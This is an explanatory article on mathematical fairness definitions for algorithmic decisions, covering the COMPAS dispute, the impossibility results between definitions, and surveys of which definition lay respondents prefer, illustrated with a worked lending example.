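# Surveys of which mathematical fairness definition the public prefers for algorithmic decisions

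## The fairness definitions and what a survey of them asks

Algorithms help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail and whom a hospital screens for cancer. Computer scientists have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of what makes such decisions fair to different groups of people, and many of these definitions conflict. Since 2018, researchers have been asking people without technical training which definition they prefer. The answers differ from study to study, partly because the researchers don't all ask the same question.

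### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that scores a criminal defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of Broward scores, matched them to later criminal records and counted every score of 5 or more as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). ProPublica took this as evidence of bias against Black defendants.

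Northpointe responded with a different calculation, the share of people with a higher-risk score who went on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own counts, that share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk score meant nearly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Flores and colleagues also rejected ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and they examined the scores themselves, without a cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues gave an example of that kind of evidence in the *Washington Post* (2016), reporting that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

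*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes Northpointe's defence as a claim about the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend. *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a claim that the tool was equally accurate for both groups. By ProPublica's counts, the shares of correct predictions were close, at 64% for Black and 67% for white defendants, but this is a different measure from the 63% and 59% above, which are the shares of higher-risk defendants who reoffended. The difference matters because Harrison and colleagues went on to ask the public about equal accuracy.

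ProPublica's data also contained an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mishandled a date cutoff, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend but has little effect on the false positive rates, so the gap ProPublica reported remains. The two sides disagreed mainly because they had picked different definitions of fairness, and COMPAS met one but not the other.

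### A lender and two groups

A hypothetical lender can illustrate how the definitions differ. It has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, here repayment, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In each group, the lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

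| | A, approved | A, refused | B, approved | B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Would not repay | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

The applicants in each group fall into four cells of a table. If approval counts as the positive prediction, approved applicants are true positives if they would repay and false positives if they would default. Refused applicants are false negatives if they would have repaid and true negatives if they would have defaulted. A real lender can never complete this table, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

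Almost every definition below compares a fraction built from these cells across the two groups. The choice of denominator matters. "What share of repayers got a loan?" and "What share of loans went to repayers?" have the same numerator, 40 in group A and 16 in group B, but quite different answers. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fair machine learning also presents the two families of rates as differing by a swap of event and condition. ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures differed by the same swap.

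### Seven definitions

D = 1 means an applicant is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and A and B are the groups. P(D = 1 | A) is the chance that a member of group A is approved.

**Demographic parity**, also known as statistical parity, holds when each group gets loans at the same rate, or P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A lender could meet it by picking applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would violate it, because it would approve only the 50 repayers in group A and the 20 in group B.

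**Equal opportunity**, one of the replacements they proposed, requires the true positive rate to be the same for both groups: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B). People who would repay a loan then have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to.

**Equalised odds** is Hardt and colleagues' stricter version of equal opportunity. It keeps the equation for equal opportunity and adds P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B), so people who would default must also have the same chance of a loan in both groups. A perfect model satisfies both conditions, but Hardt and colleagues point out that a useless model that refuses everybody does too.

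**Predictive parity** requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B). Chouldechova reports this as Northpointe's definition.

**Calibration** applies to a score S before anyone sets a cutoff. It requires that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every value s, so a score of 7 means the same risk in both groups. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, a similar-sounding definition, once a lender or a court picks a cutoff. Suppose everyone above 4 counts as high risk. If one group's high-risk members mostly score 5 and the other's mostly score 9, the high-risk label means a different risk in each group, even though each individual score means the same risk in both.

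**Accuracy parity** holds when P(D = Y | A) = P(D = Y | B), meaning the share of correct predictions is the same in both groups. The kinds of mistakes can still differ. The lender's model makes 20 mistakes in each group, but 10 of those in group A are refusals of people who would have repaid, compared with only 4 in group B. The rest are loans to people who will default, 10 in group A and 16 in group B.

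**Individual fairness** definitions compare people instead of groups. The best-known, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), requires that dist(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d(x, y) measures how different applicants x and y are for the purpose at hand, M(x) is the set of chances the rule gives to x, and dist is the gap between two such sets. If d is 0.1 and x has a 70% chance of a loan, then y must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply d, but admit that justifying its availability is among the most challenging parts of their proposal. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) lists two other individual fairness definitions. One requires never favouring a worse candidate over a better one, and the other requires giving each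 person a chance of approval in proportion to the chance that they are the best choice.

The table below shows the results for the lender's model. The model's only outputs are "approved" and "refused", so these serve as its two possible scores for calibration.

| Definition | Group A | Group B | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: approved, out of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% | no |
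| Equal opportunity: approved, out of repayers | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | yes |
| Equalised odds: the line above, plus approved out of defaulters | 80%, and 10/50 = 20% | 80%, and 16/80 = 20% | yes |
| Predictive parity: repayers, out of approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% | no |
| Calibration: the line above, plus repayers out of refused | 80%, and 10/50 = 20% | 50%, and 4/68 = 6% | no |
| Accuracy parity: correct predictions, out of all | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% | yes |
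| Individual fairness | depends on d | depends on d | unknown |

This is the reverse of COMPAS, since the groups have equal error rates but the predictive value of an approval differs between them. The counts don't show how similar any two applicants are, so they can't establish whether the decisions meet individual fairness. Adjusting the model can't satisfy every definition either, because most of these definitions cannot hold together when base rates differ.

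The names of these definitions vary more than the table shows. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent". Srivastava and colleagues use "error parity" for accuracy parity. A University of Toronto course page uses "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates, while Hardt and colleagues use it for equal true positive rates. The two conditions are equivalent if the positive and negative labels are swapped, so the difference may come from which outcome each source calls "positive".

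### When a positive is a harm

In lending, a positive prediction means getting a loan, but in the COMPAS data it means being predicted to commit a crime, which can lead to jail. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, treat failure on parole as the positive and remark that the labels are arbitrary. The choice doesn't affect the arithmetic, but survey respondents need to know it to tell which error harms the person being judged. In lending, a false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, while in criminal justice, a false positive can jail someone who would not have reoffended. Hardt and colleagues had defined equal opportunity for people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as those who do not default. In the criminal case these are the people who do not reoffend, and protecting them means equalising false positive rates,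 which is the interpretation given on the Toronto page.

Chouldechova calculates how a gap in false positive rates affects the penalties people receive. Suppose a court gives every high-risk defendant the longer of two penalties and everyone else the shorter. Then, among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties were twelve months apart, ProPublica's rates would give such Black defendants about two and a half months more than white defendants, on average. She also notes that some agencies use risk scores to steer people towards help. In that setting a high-risk label is closer to a benefit, so the same gap would mean something different.

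The same decision can help one person and harm another. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give the example of a treatment with severe side effects, which is good for a patient who has the disease and bad for one who does not. They follow earlier work in assigning a separate value to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, and they observe that using the usual rates implicitly assumes a positive decision is worth the same to everybody. In the loan example, group B contains 16 people who get a loan and will default on it. Demographic parity counts those as 16 good outcomes. A respondent who thinks an unaffordable loan is a misfortune would disagree, but an approval rate cannot reflect that opinion.

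### Choosing, judging fair, judging discriminatory

Suppose a respondent sees the lender's results. A researcher could ask her whether the lender should use this model, whether the result looks fair, or whether it looks discriminatory. Surveys tend to treat these as the same question, though one person can reasonably answer each differently. She might call the gap in approvals unfair because she blames it on old inequalities in wealth, but deny that the model discriminates because applicants who would repay are approved at the same rate in both groups. She might still want the lender to use the model because the available alternative is worse.

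Srivastava and colleagues present their main result as a finding about which definition best captures people's perception of fairness. To get it, they asked participants which of two algorithms was "more discriminatory". In a second survey, about accuracy, they asked which algorithm was morally more desirable to deploy, which is a question about choosing an algorithm. The same person's answers to these two questions might fit different definitions.

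Harrison and colleagues measured fairness and bias separately, and their data show that people's judgments of the two can differ. They recruited 502 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed each worker two models for granting bail. Participants rated each model separately for fairness, bias and usefulness before saying which they would rather see used. About 39% rated at least one model as "not at all" or only "somewhat" biased and also "not at all" or only "somewhat" fair. One participant explained that mistakenly denying bail to 35% of defendants seemed a high error rate, but that the model was unbiased because it did so equally to both races.

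Participants often judged a model unbiased but still unfair, and almost never judged one biased but fair. A survey that asks only about discrimination will therefore probably miss people who think a model is too harsh or makes too many errors for everyone. A forced choice between two models can also miss respondents who want neither, so Harrison and colleagues also asked whether people would prefer a human judge.

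Besides wording the question, a survey designer has to choose the setting, the groups and which group comes off worse. Srivastava and colleagues showed respondents ten imaginary people, marked by race and gender, with the true and predicted outcome for each, and kept the two algorithms equally accurate. Harrison and colleagues showed percentages for white and African-American defendants, randomly varied which group was at a disadvantage, and made up rates where the COMPAS data had none. The designer also has to decide whether respondents pick one option or use a scale, whether to check their understanding, and how much to explain. Harrison and colleagues told participants about defendants "mistakenly denied bail" instead of using the term "false positive". They also left out equalised odds because they thought it was too hard to explain briefly, so respondents could not choose it.

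## Which definitions cannot hold together

If a survey let respondents tick every definition they like, some would surely tick demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, but no lender that makes any loans to groups A and B could satisfy all three. Because of such conflicts, Srivastava and colleagues asked which single definition suits a given setting. The conflicts were known before COMPAS. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace them to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once. But some definitions are compatible, and some conflicts are mild enough to ignore, so survey writers have to work out which options are really alternatives.

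### Predictive parity and equalised odds

Chouldechova's proof rests on one equation. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Of the pN people who would repay, the lender approves TPR × pN. Of the (1 − p)N who would default, it approves FPR × (1 − p)N. Now write PPV, short for positive predictive value, for the share of approved applicants who repay. For each approved repayer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters, which at a PPV of 80% means one defaulter for every four repayers. So

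FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose the lender wants a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 80% in both groups. The product of the last two factors is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for both. The first factor, the odds of repayment, is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rates must be 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Any model that meets both targets will have these false positive rates, however the lender builds it.

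Chouldechova reports that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended. Those base rates are probably too high because of the date error Barenstein later found, but the argument depends only on the rates being different. The odds of reoffending are 1.04 and 0.64, so a tool with equal PPV and equal TPR would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of about 1.9, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff, while predictive parity held at cutoffs of 4 or higher, with high risk defined as a score above the cutoff.

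A lender can meet predictive parity and equalised odds together if it never approves a defaulter and approves the same share of repayers in each group. Few lenders can predict repayment with that certainty. Such a lender has a PPV of 100%, which makes the middle factor zero, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever the base rates. For example, it would meet both definitions if it approved 25 of the 50 repayers in group A, 10 of the 20 in group B and nobody else, even though it would turn away half the good borrowers.

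### Calibration and balanced scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. This is slightly stricter than calibration as defined earlier, which only requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups.
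- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If ten people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and calibration means that three of them would repay. Adding up over all the scores, the total score in a group equals the number of repayers in it. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. The two balance conditions make x and y the same for both groups. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

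(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

This reduces to x = 1 − y for group A, where p is 50%, and to x = (1 − y)/4 for group B, where p is 20%. Both can be true only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every repayer must get a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and the contradiction would disappear. The lender could then satisfy all three conditions by giving every applicant the same score, though that score would not help it tell repayers from defaulters.

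Calibration also closes the loophole, because it requires refused applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups. The lender that approved only sure repayers would refuse 75 people in group A, of whom 25 (33%) would have repaid, and 90 in group B, of whom 10 (11%) would have repaid.

Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms. A judge may have other advantages over a model, but a judge who can't predict perfectly who will reoffend is subject to the same limit.

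### Demographic parity and equalised odds

A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Under equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting group B's approval rate from group A's then leaves

gap in approvals = (pA − pB)(TPR − FPR).

The lender's model from the previous section has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. The gap between its approval rates of 50% and 32% equals the difference in base rates times the difference between TPR and FPR, or 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Demographic parity requires that gap to be zero. Since the base rates differ, TPR would have to equal FPR, and somebody who would repay would have the same chance of a loan as somebody who would default, as in a lottery.

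Matsui Smola and Smola prove the corresponding result for scores. If a score has the same distribution in both groups overall, among repayers, and among defaulters, it carries no information about who will repay. They also show that when base rates differ, no calibrated score can have the same overall distribution in both groups.

The same subtraction shows that, under equalised odds, the gap in accuracy is (pA − pB)(TPR + FPR − 1). The lender's model is equally accurate in both groups only because its TPR of 80% and FPR of 20% happen to add up to 100%. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, it would still meet equalised odds, but its accuracy would be 85% in group A and 82% in group B.

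### Compatible pairs and three lending rules

*Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) looks for combinations of fairness conditions that can hold together, whereas most work on these conflicts looks for combinations that can't. It considers seven conditions that each equalise a single quantity, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, predictive parity and accuracy parity. It counts a combination as possible if, for a range of unequal base rates, the numbers of true and false positives and negatives can vary rather than being fixed at trivial values. All 21 pairs are possible, but no combination of more than three is. Equalised odds counts as two of the seven conditions, so its clash with demographic parity involves three conditions and doesn't contradict the result for pairs.

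Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together. The lender can approve 20 of the 100 applicants in each group, with 16 of those 20 repaying in each group. This doesn't contradict the result about calibrated scores, because predictive parity concerns only the people who get loans. Among the 80 people refused in each group, 34 would have repaid in group A and only 4 in group B.

Demographic parity and equal overall error rates can both hold when base rates differ, although Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, remarks in passing that they are inconsistent. If the lender approves 35 people from each group, and 31 of those in group A and 16 of those in group B repay, it decides correctly for 77% of each group.

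The table sets three possible rules for the lender side by side. Rule 1 is the model from the previous section.

| | Rule 1, A | Rule 1, B | Rule 2, A | Rule 2, B | Rule 3, A | Rule 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 50% | 32% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Approved, out of repayers (TPR) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 32% | 80% |
| Approved, out of defaulters (FPR) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% | 5% |
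| Repayers, out of approved (PPV) | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Repayers, out of refused | 20% | 6% | 20% | 5% | 43% | 5% |
| Correct predictions, out of all | 80% | 80% | 80% | 92% | 62% | 92% |

Rule 1 meets equalised odds, and with it equal opportunity and accuracy parity. Rule 2 meets equal opportunity and predictive parity. Rule 3 meets demographic parity and predictive parity.

Each rule requires sufficiently accurate predictions, and the table doesn't show whether a lender can make them. Rules 1 and 2 treat group A identically. In group B they approve the same number of repayers, but Rule 2 avoids 12 of the 16 loans that Rule 1 makes to defaulters. A lender can use Rule 2 only if it can distinguish those 12 people from the repayers, and a lender that can do so would make needlessly worse decisions about group B if it adopted Rule 1. A respondent who prefers Rule 2 may therefore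 like its better predictions and have no opinion about predictive parity.

Rule 3 treats group B the same as Rule 2 does. It equalizes approval rates by refusing 30 more people in group A, 24 of whom would have repaid. The lender couldn't instead raise group B's approval rate to match group A's and keep predictive parity, because group B has only 20 repayers and a PPV of 80% limits it to 25 approvals. Someone who chose "equal approval rates" from an abstract description might have expected more loans for group B rather than fewer for group A.

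The lender could carry out Rule 3 in group A by randomly choosing 20 of the 50 people it would approve under Rule 2. Approving the safest 20 instead, if its model can rank them, would push group A's PPV above 80% and break predictive parity. Wilms and Heitz show that even the rule that serves a decision-maker best while equalising PPV sometimes sets an upper limit on the chance of success, so it rejects the strongest candidates in a group and accepts weaker ones. Whether that happens depends on how the chances of success are spread within each group, which can't be worked out from base rates alone.

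### Settling for nearly equal

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, then the base rates must be close to equal or the predictions close to perfect. "Close" here means only that the departure from equal base rates or perfect prediction shrinks towards zero as the departure from the three conditions does. The theorem alone doesn't show whether allowing a difference of, say, five percentage points would remove the conflict in practice.

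The equation behind Matsui Smola and Smola's proof shows how far demographic parity and equalised odds still conflict when small differences between groups are allowed. If approval rates, true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR) may each differ by up to five points, then (pA − pB)(TPR − FPR), with the rates taken from group B, can be at most ten points. In the loan example, where base rates are 30 points apart, the TPR in group B can be at most 33 points above the FPR, compared with 60 in the lender's model, so the conflict remains serious. With base rates 12 points apart, as Chouldechova reports for COMPAS, the limit is 83 points, and few models of human behaviour predict well enough to reach it. If base rates differ by ten points or less, there is no limit on the gap between TPR and FPR.

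In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied the harder combination of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate (the share of repayers refused, or 1 − TPR). They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted by computer the combinations that stayed within a given tolerance. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with ten points. At a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations when base rates differed by less than about 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%.

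The loan example falls outside that range, but even there a tolerance of five points can be enough. Suppose the lender approves 43 people in group A, of whom 40 repay, and 18 in group B, of whom 16 repay. The TPR is then 80% in both groups, the PPV is 93% in A and 89% in B, and the FPR is 6% in A and 2.5% in B, so the groups are within five points of each other on all three measures. The lender no longer needs perfect prediction, but it does need a very good model that approves only 3 of the 50 defaulters in group A, where its present model approves 10.

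A lender can also stay within five points by approving very few applicants. If it makes 15 loans in group A and 5 in group B, with 12 and 4 repaid, PPV is 80% in both groups and the TPRs are 24% and 20%. The FPRs, 6% and 1.25%, are less than five points apart, yet a defaulter in group A is nearly five times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. Bell and colleagues were aware of this problem, and in their experiments on real data they replaced the five-point tolerance with a requirement that the ratio between two groups' rates lie between 0.8 and 1.2. That is stricter for small rates but looser for large ones. For example, it allows a PPV of 70% in one group and 84% in the other.

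Those experiments used five datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and the American Community Survey. For each outcome and each way of dividing people into groups, the experiments tested whether a list of some length, such as 5% or 50% of the people in the dataset, could satisfy all three conditions without a loss of PPV. At least one length worked in 29 of the 32 cases. In the Taiwanese loan data, the closest to this section's example, every length worked when people were grouped by sex, where default rates differed by 3.3 points, but none worked when they were grouped by education, where rates differed by up to 15 points. The rarity of the outcome also matters. On the Ukrainian language exam, the rates for the two sexes differed by only 6.4 points, but no list worked because the outcome was rare in both groups.

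These results are weaker than they sound, because an optimiser chose each list using the true outcomes, and the experimenters added mistakes by requiring 30% of every list to be wrong. Bell and colleagues argue that if such a list exists, so does a model that would produce it, but that model could be just a copy of the list. They leave open how anyone would find a usable model without knowing the outcomes in advance. The experiments do establish that such lists often exist, at least where base rates are similar.

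Bell and colleagues also overstate one of the conflicts they set out to relax. They write as though equal accuracy, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates could hold together exactly only with equal base rates or perfect prediction, but Rule 1 meets all three conditions without either. For a tolerance of γ and a difference in base rates of g, they calculate that a fraction 4γ/g − 4γ²/g² of all possible pairs of error rates will nearly meet all three. In the loan example, with a tolerance of five points, that fraction is 56%, which includes the error rates of a model that decides by tossing a coin.

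For a survey, the size of the conflict in the real setting therefore matters as much as its existence. If base rates are 30 points apart, respondents face a hard choice between Rules 1, 2 and 3. If they are five points apart, "roughly equal on all of these" may be a realistic option, and a survey that forces people to pick one definition will exaggerate the disagreement. Dividing people by both race and gender can make the conflict larger, because the largest difference in base rates among the smaller groups is at least as large as the difference between the original groups.

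### Are the definitions requirements of fairness?

Hedden accepts the mathematics but questions its importance. If most of these definitions aren't necessary for fairness, then a model that violates them may still be fair, and there is no dilemma.

Hedden argues from an imaginary case in which each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm doesn't use the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair.

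Room A contains 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B contains 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, both rooms have the same base rate, with 10 of 20 people getting heads. The algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose chance is above 50%, which is 60% of room A and 50% of room B. Its predictions are correct for 80% of people in room A and 60% in room B. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive value is 75% and 60%. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration. It violates the others because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has mostly borderline ones, and nobody can predict a nearly fair coin well.

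Hedden's argument doesn't require such rooms to exist in real life, because one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. But their absence from real life matters a good deal to how much follows from the argument. Hedden himself acknowledges that nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and that being there has no effect on how a coin lands. He also allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence that an algorithm is unfair in some other way. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, whose central claim is that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One obvious difference is that the label on a person's coin gives that person's own chance of heads, whereas a lender has to guess from how other people with similar records behaved. If those records are less informative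 for group B, its members are worse off because of the lender's ignorance, which isn't true of anybody in room B.

Matsui Smola and Smola reach a mathematical conclusion similar to Hedden's but interpret it the opposite way. They prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can pass any finite list of fairness comparisons and still fail another one, even if the groups have equal base rates. They call what remains "residual unfairness". Hedden would not consider the difference between his two rooms unfair. No proof can settle that disagreement, and it is reasonable to ask the public about it.

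Calibration can also conflict with the requirement that predictions ignore which group a person belongs to. Hedden imagines that the coins have lost their labels, but that everyone knows coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and coins in room B a 30% chance. A calibrated prediction then has to depend on the room, which is the person's group in this example. Hedden would give up the requirement to ignore group membership, but respondents who have just read about race and bail might not.

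Even if Hedden is right, his conclusion concerns predictions, while most of the surveys ask about decisions. A lender with a perfectly calibrated score still has to choose a cutoff, and it could use one for everybody or a different one for each group. Hedden regards separate cutoffs as a legitimate response to an unjust outcome. He also suggests leaving the algorithm alone and fixing the injustice elsewhere, much as a city might charge drivers for entering at rush hour and cut income tax for low earners to compensate. A respondent who would rather compensate group B through the tax system than through loan approvals has a coherent view, but she can't express it by choosing among fairness definitions.

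## Showing people finished allocations of loans and scholarships

Researchers can avoid explaining fairness definitions by showing people who got what and asking how fair the allocation was. Respondents then don't need to know what a false positive is, and the researchers work out afterwards which definition their answers fit. However, several definitions can fit the same answer.

### Dividing $50,000 between two applicants

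*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2020) described a loan officer who had to divide $50,000 between two applicants, each of whom had asked for the full amount to start a business. In the basic version, the applicants differed only in their "loan repayment rate". Each participant saw one of four pairs of rates and rated three ways of dividing the money from 1 ("not fair at all") to 9 ("completely fair"). "All A" gave everything to A, the applicant with the higher rate. "Equal" gave each applicant $25,000. "Ratio" divided the money in proportion to their repayment rates.

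| Repayment rates of A and B | Ratio gives A | Ratio gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 | $23,810 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 | $18,182 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 | $8,333 |

In the first pair, Ratio and Equal differ by only $1,190 per person. In the third, Ratio is much closer to All A than to Equal. Ratio divides the money less unevenly in the fourth pair than in the third, even though A is certain to repay. This is because A's repayment rate is five times B's in the fourth pair and nine times B's in the third.

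Saxena and colleagues ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk and paid each participant 20 cents. In March 2018, 200 people saw only the repayment rates. A month later, 1,800 others were also told that one applicant was Black and the other white, with the higher rate randomly assigned to one of them. In early 2019, another 1,800 saw a man and a woman instead, both white. The table below lists the statistically significant differences in ratings.

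| Who A was | 55/50 | 70/40 | 90/10 | 100/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Ratio and Equal above All A | Ratio above both others | Ratio and All A above Equal | Ratio above Equal |
| White, or a man | Ratio and Equal above All A | Ratio above Equal, Equal above All A | Ratio above both others | Ratio above both others |
| Black | Ratio and Equal above All A | Ratio above both others | Ratio and All A above Equal | Ratio and All A above Equal |
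| A woman | Ratio and Equal above All A | Ratio above both others | Ratio above All A, All A above Equal | Ratio and All A above Equal |

Saxena and colleagues report no case in which another split scored significantly higher than Ratio, but Ratio never beat Equal at 55/50, where the two splits were almost the same. It also failed to beat All A in several of the cases where A was far more likely to repay. In the first experiment, this may be partly because there were only about 50 people for each pair of rates. The later experiments had more than 200 for each combination of rates and race or gender, and in those Ratio beat All A at 90/10 and 100/20 when A was white or a man.

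Versions of *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* differ in what they claim, so anyone citing it should check which one they have. In the 2018 preprint, Saxena and colleagues reported that participants preferred Ratio to Equal even at 55/50 in the first experiment, and preferred Ratio to All A at every pair of rates in the second, regardless of A's race. The 2019 workshop version and the 2020 version describe the same participants but make neither claim.

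### Inferring a definition from a favourite split

The three splits were meant to distinguish three definitions of individual fairness. One was Dwork and colleagues' similar treatment. Another was meritocratic fairness, from Joseph and colleagues (2016), under which B must not get more than A. The third was calibrated fairness, from Liu and colleagues (2017), which divides a good in proportion to merit and, despite its name, is unrelated to calibration.

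| | All A | Equal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar treatment | depends on the measure of similarity | allowed | depends on the measure of similarity |
| Meritocratic fairness | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Calibrated fairness | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

Saxena and colleagues concluded that people tend to prefer calibrated fairness. They acknowledge that they tested outcomes and "not the definitions themselves", so they assume that people who favour a definition will rate all the splits it allows about equally. Supporters of meritocratic fairness should then rate all three splits alike, so a clear preference for Ratio is evidence that people don't favour that definition.

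That assumption is hard to defend, because meritocratic fairness rules out some splits but doesn't rank the rest. Someone can believe that B must never get more than A and also think that, at 90/10, an equal split is less fair than a proportional one. None of the three splits gave B more than A, so participants never saw a violation of meritocratic fairness, and their ratings can't show how much they would have minded one.

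Similar treatment is also harder to rule out than it seems. The obvious measure of how different two applicants are is the difference in their repayment rates. If the gap between their shares of the money can't be larger than that difference, Ratio always passes, because its gaps are 4.8, 27, 80 and 67 percentage points and the repayment rates differ by 5, 30, 80 and 80 points. All A always fails, because its gap is 100 points. With this measure, all three definitions allow Ratio. At 55/50, participants rated Ratio and Equal alike and put both above All A, as supporters of similar treatment should if the assumption about equal ratings is right.

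Ratio was also the only compromise between Equal and All A, always giving A more than half and B something. A participant who would have preferred $35,000 and $15,000 at 70/40, or who didn't want to leave anyone with nothing, would probably have rated it highest too. The ratings are good evidence that people wanted A to get more when the rates were clearly different, but the experiment would have needed other splits between Equal and All A to show that they wanted shares in exact proportion to the rates.

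Another problem with the label "calibrated fairness" is that Saxena and colleagues simplified the definition, as they mention in a footnote. The formal version would divide the money in proportion to how often each applicant repays while the other doesn't. If the two repay independently, at 70/40 A repays alone 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) and B 12% (0.4 × 0.3), so A gets $38,889 instead of $31,818. At 90/10 A gets about $49,390. At 100/20 B can never repay alone, because A always repays, so the formal definition requires All A. Participants nevertheless rated Ratio, the simplified rule, above All A at 100/20 when A was white or a man.

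All three definitions were written for choosing one person, so Saxena and colleagues converted chances of selection into amounts of money. A coin toss for the whole loan and an equal split both give each applicant $25,000 on average, but only the coin toss fully funds a business. Participants who liked sharing the money might feel differently about bail or a job, which two people can't share.

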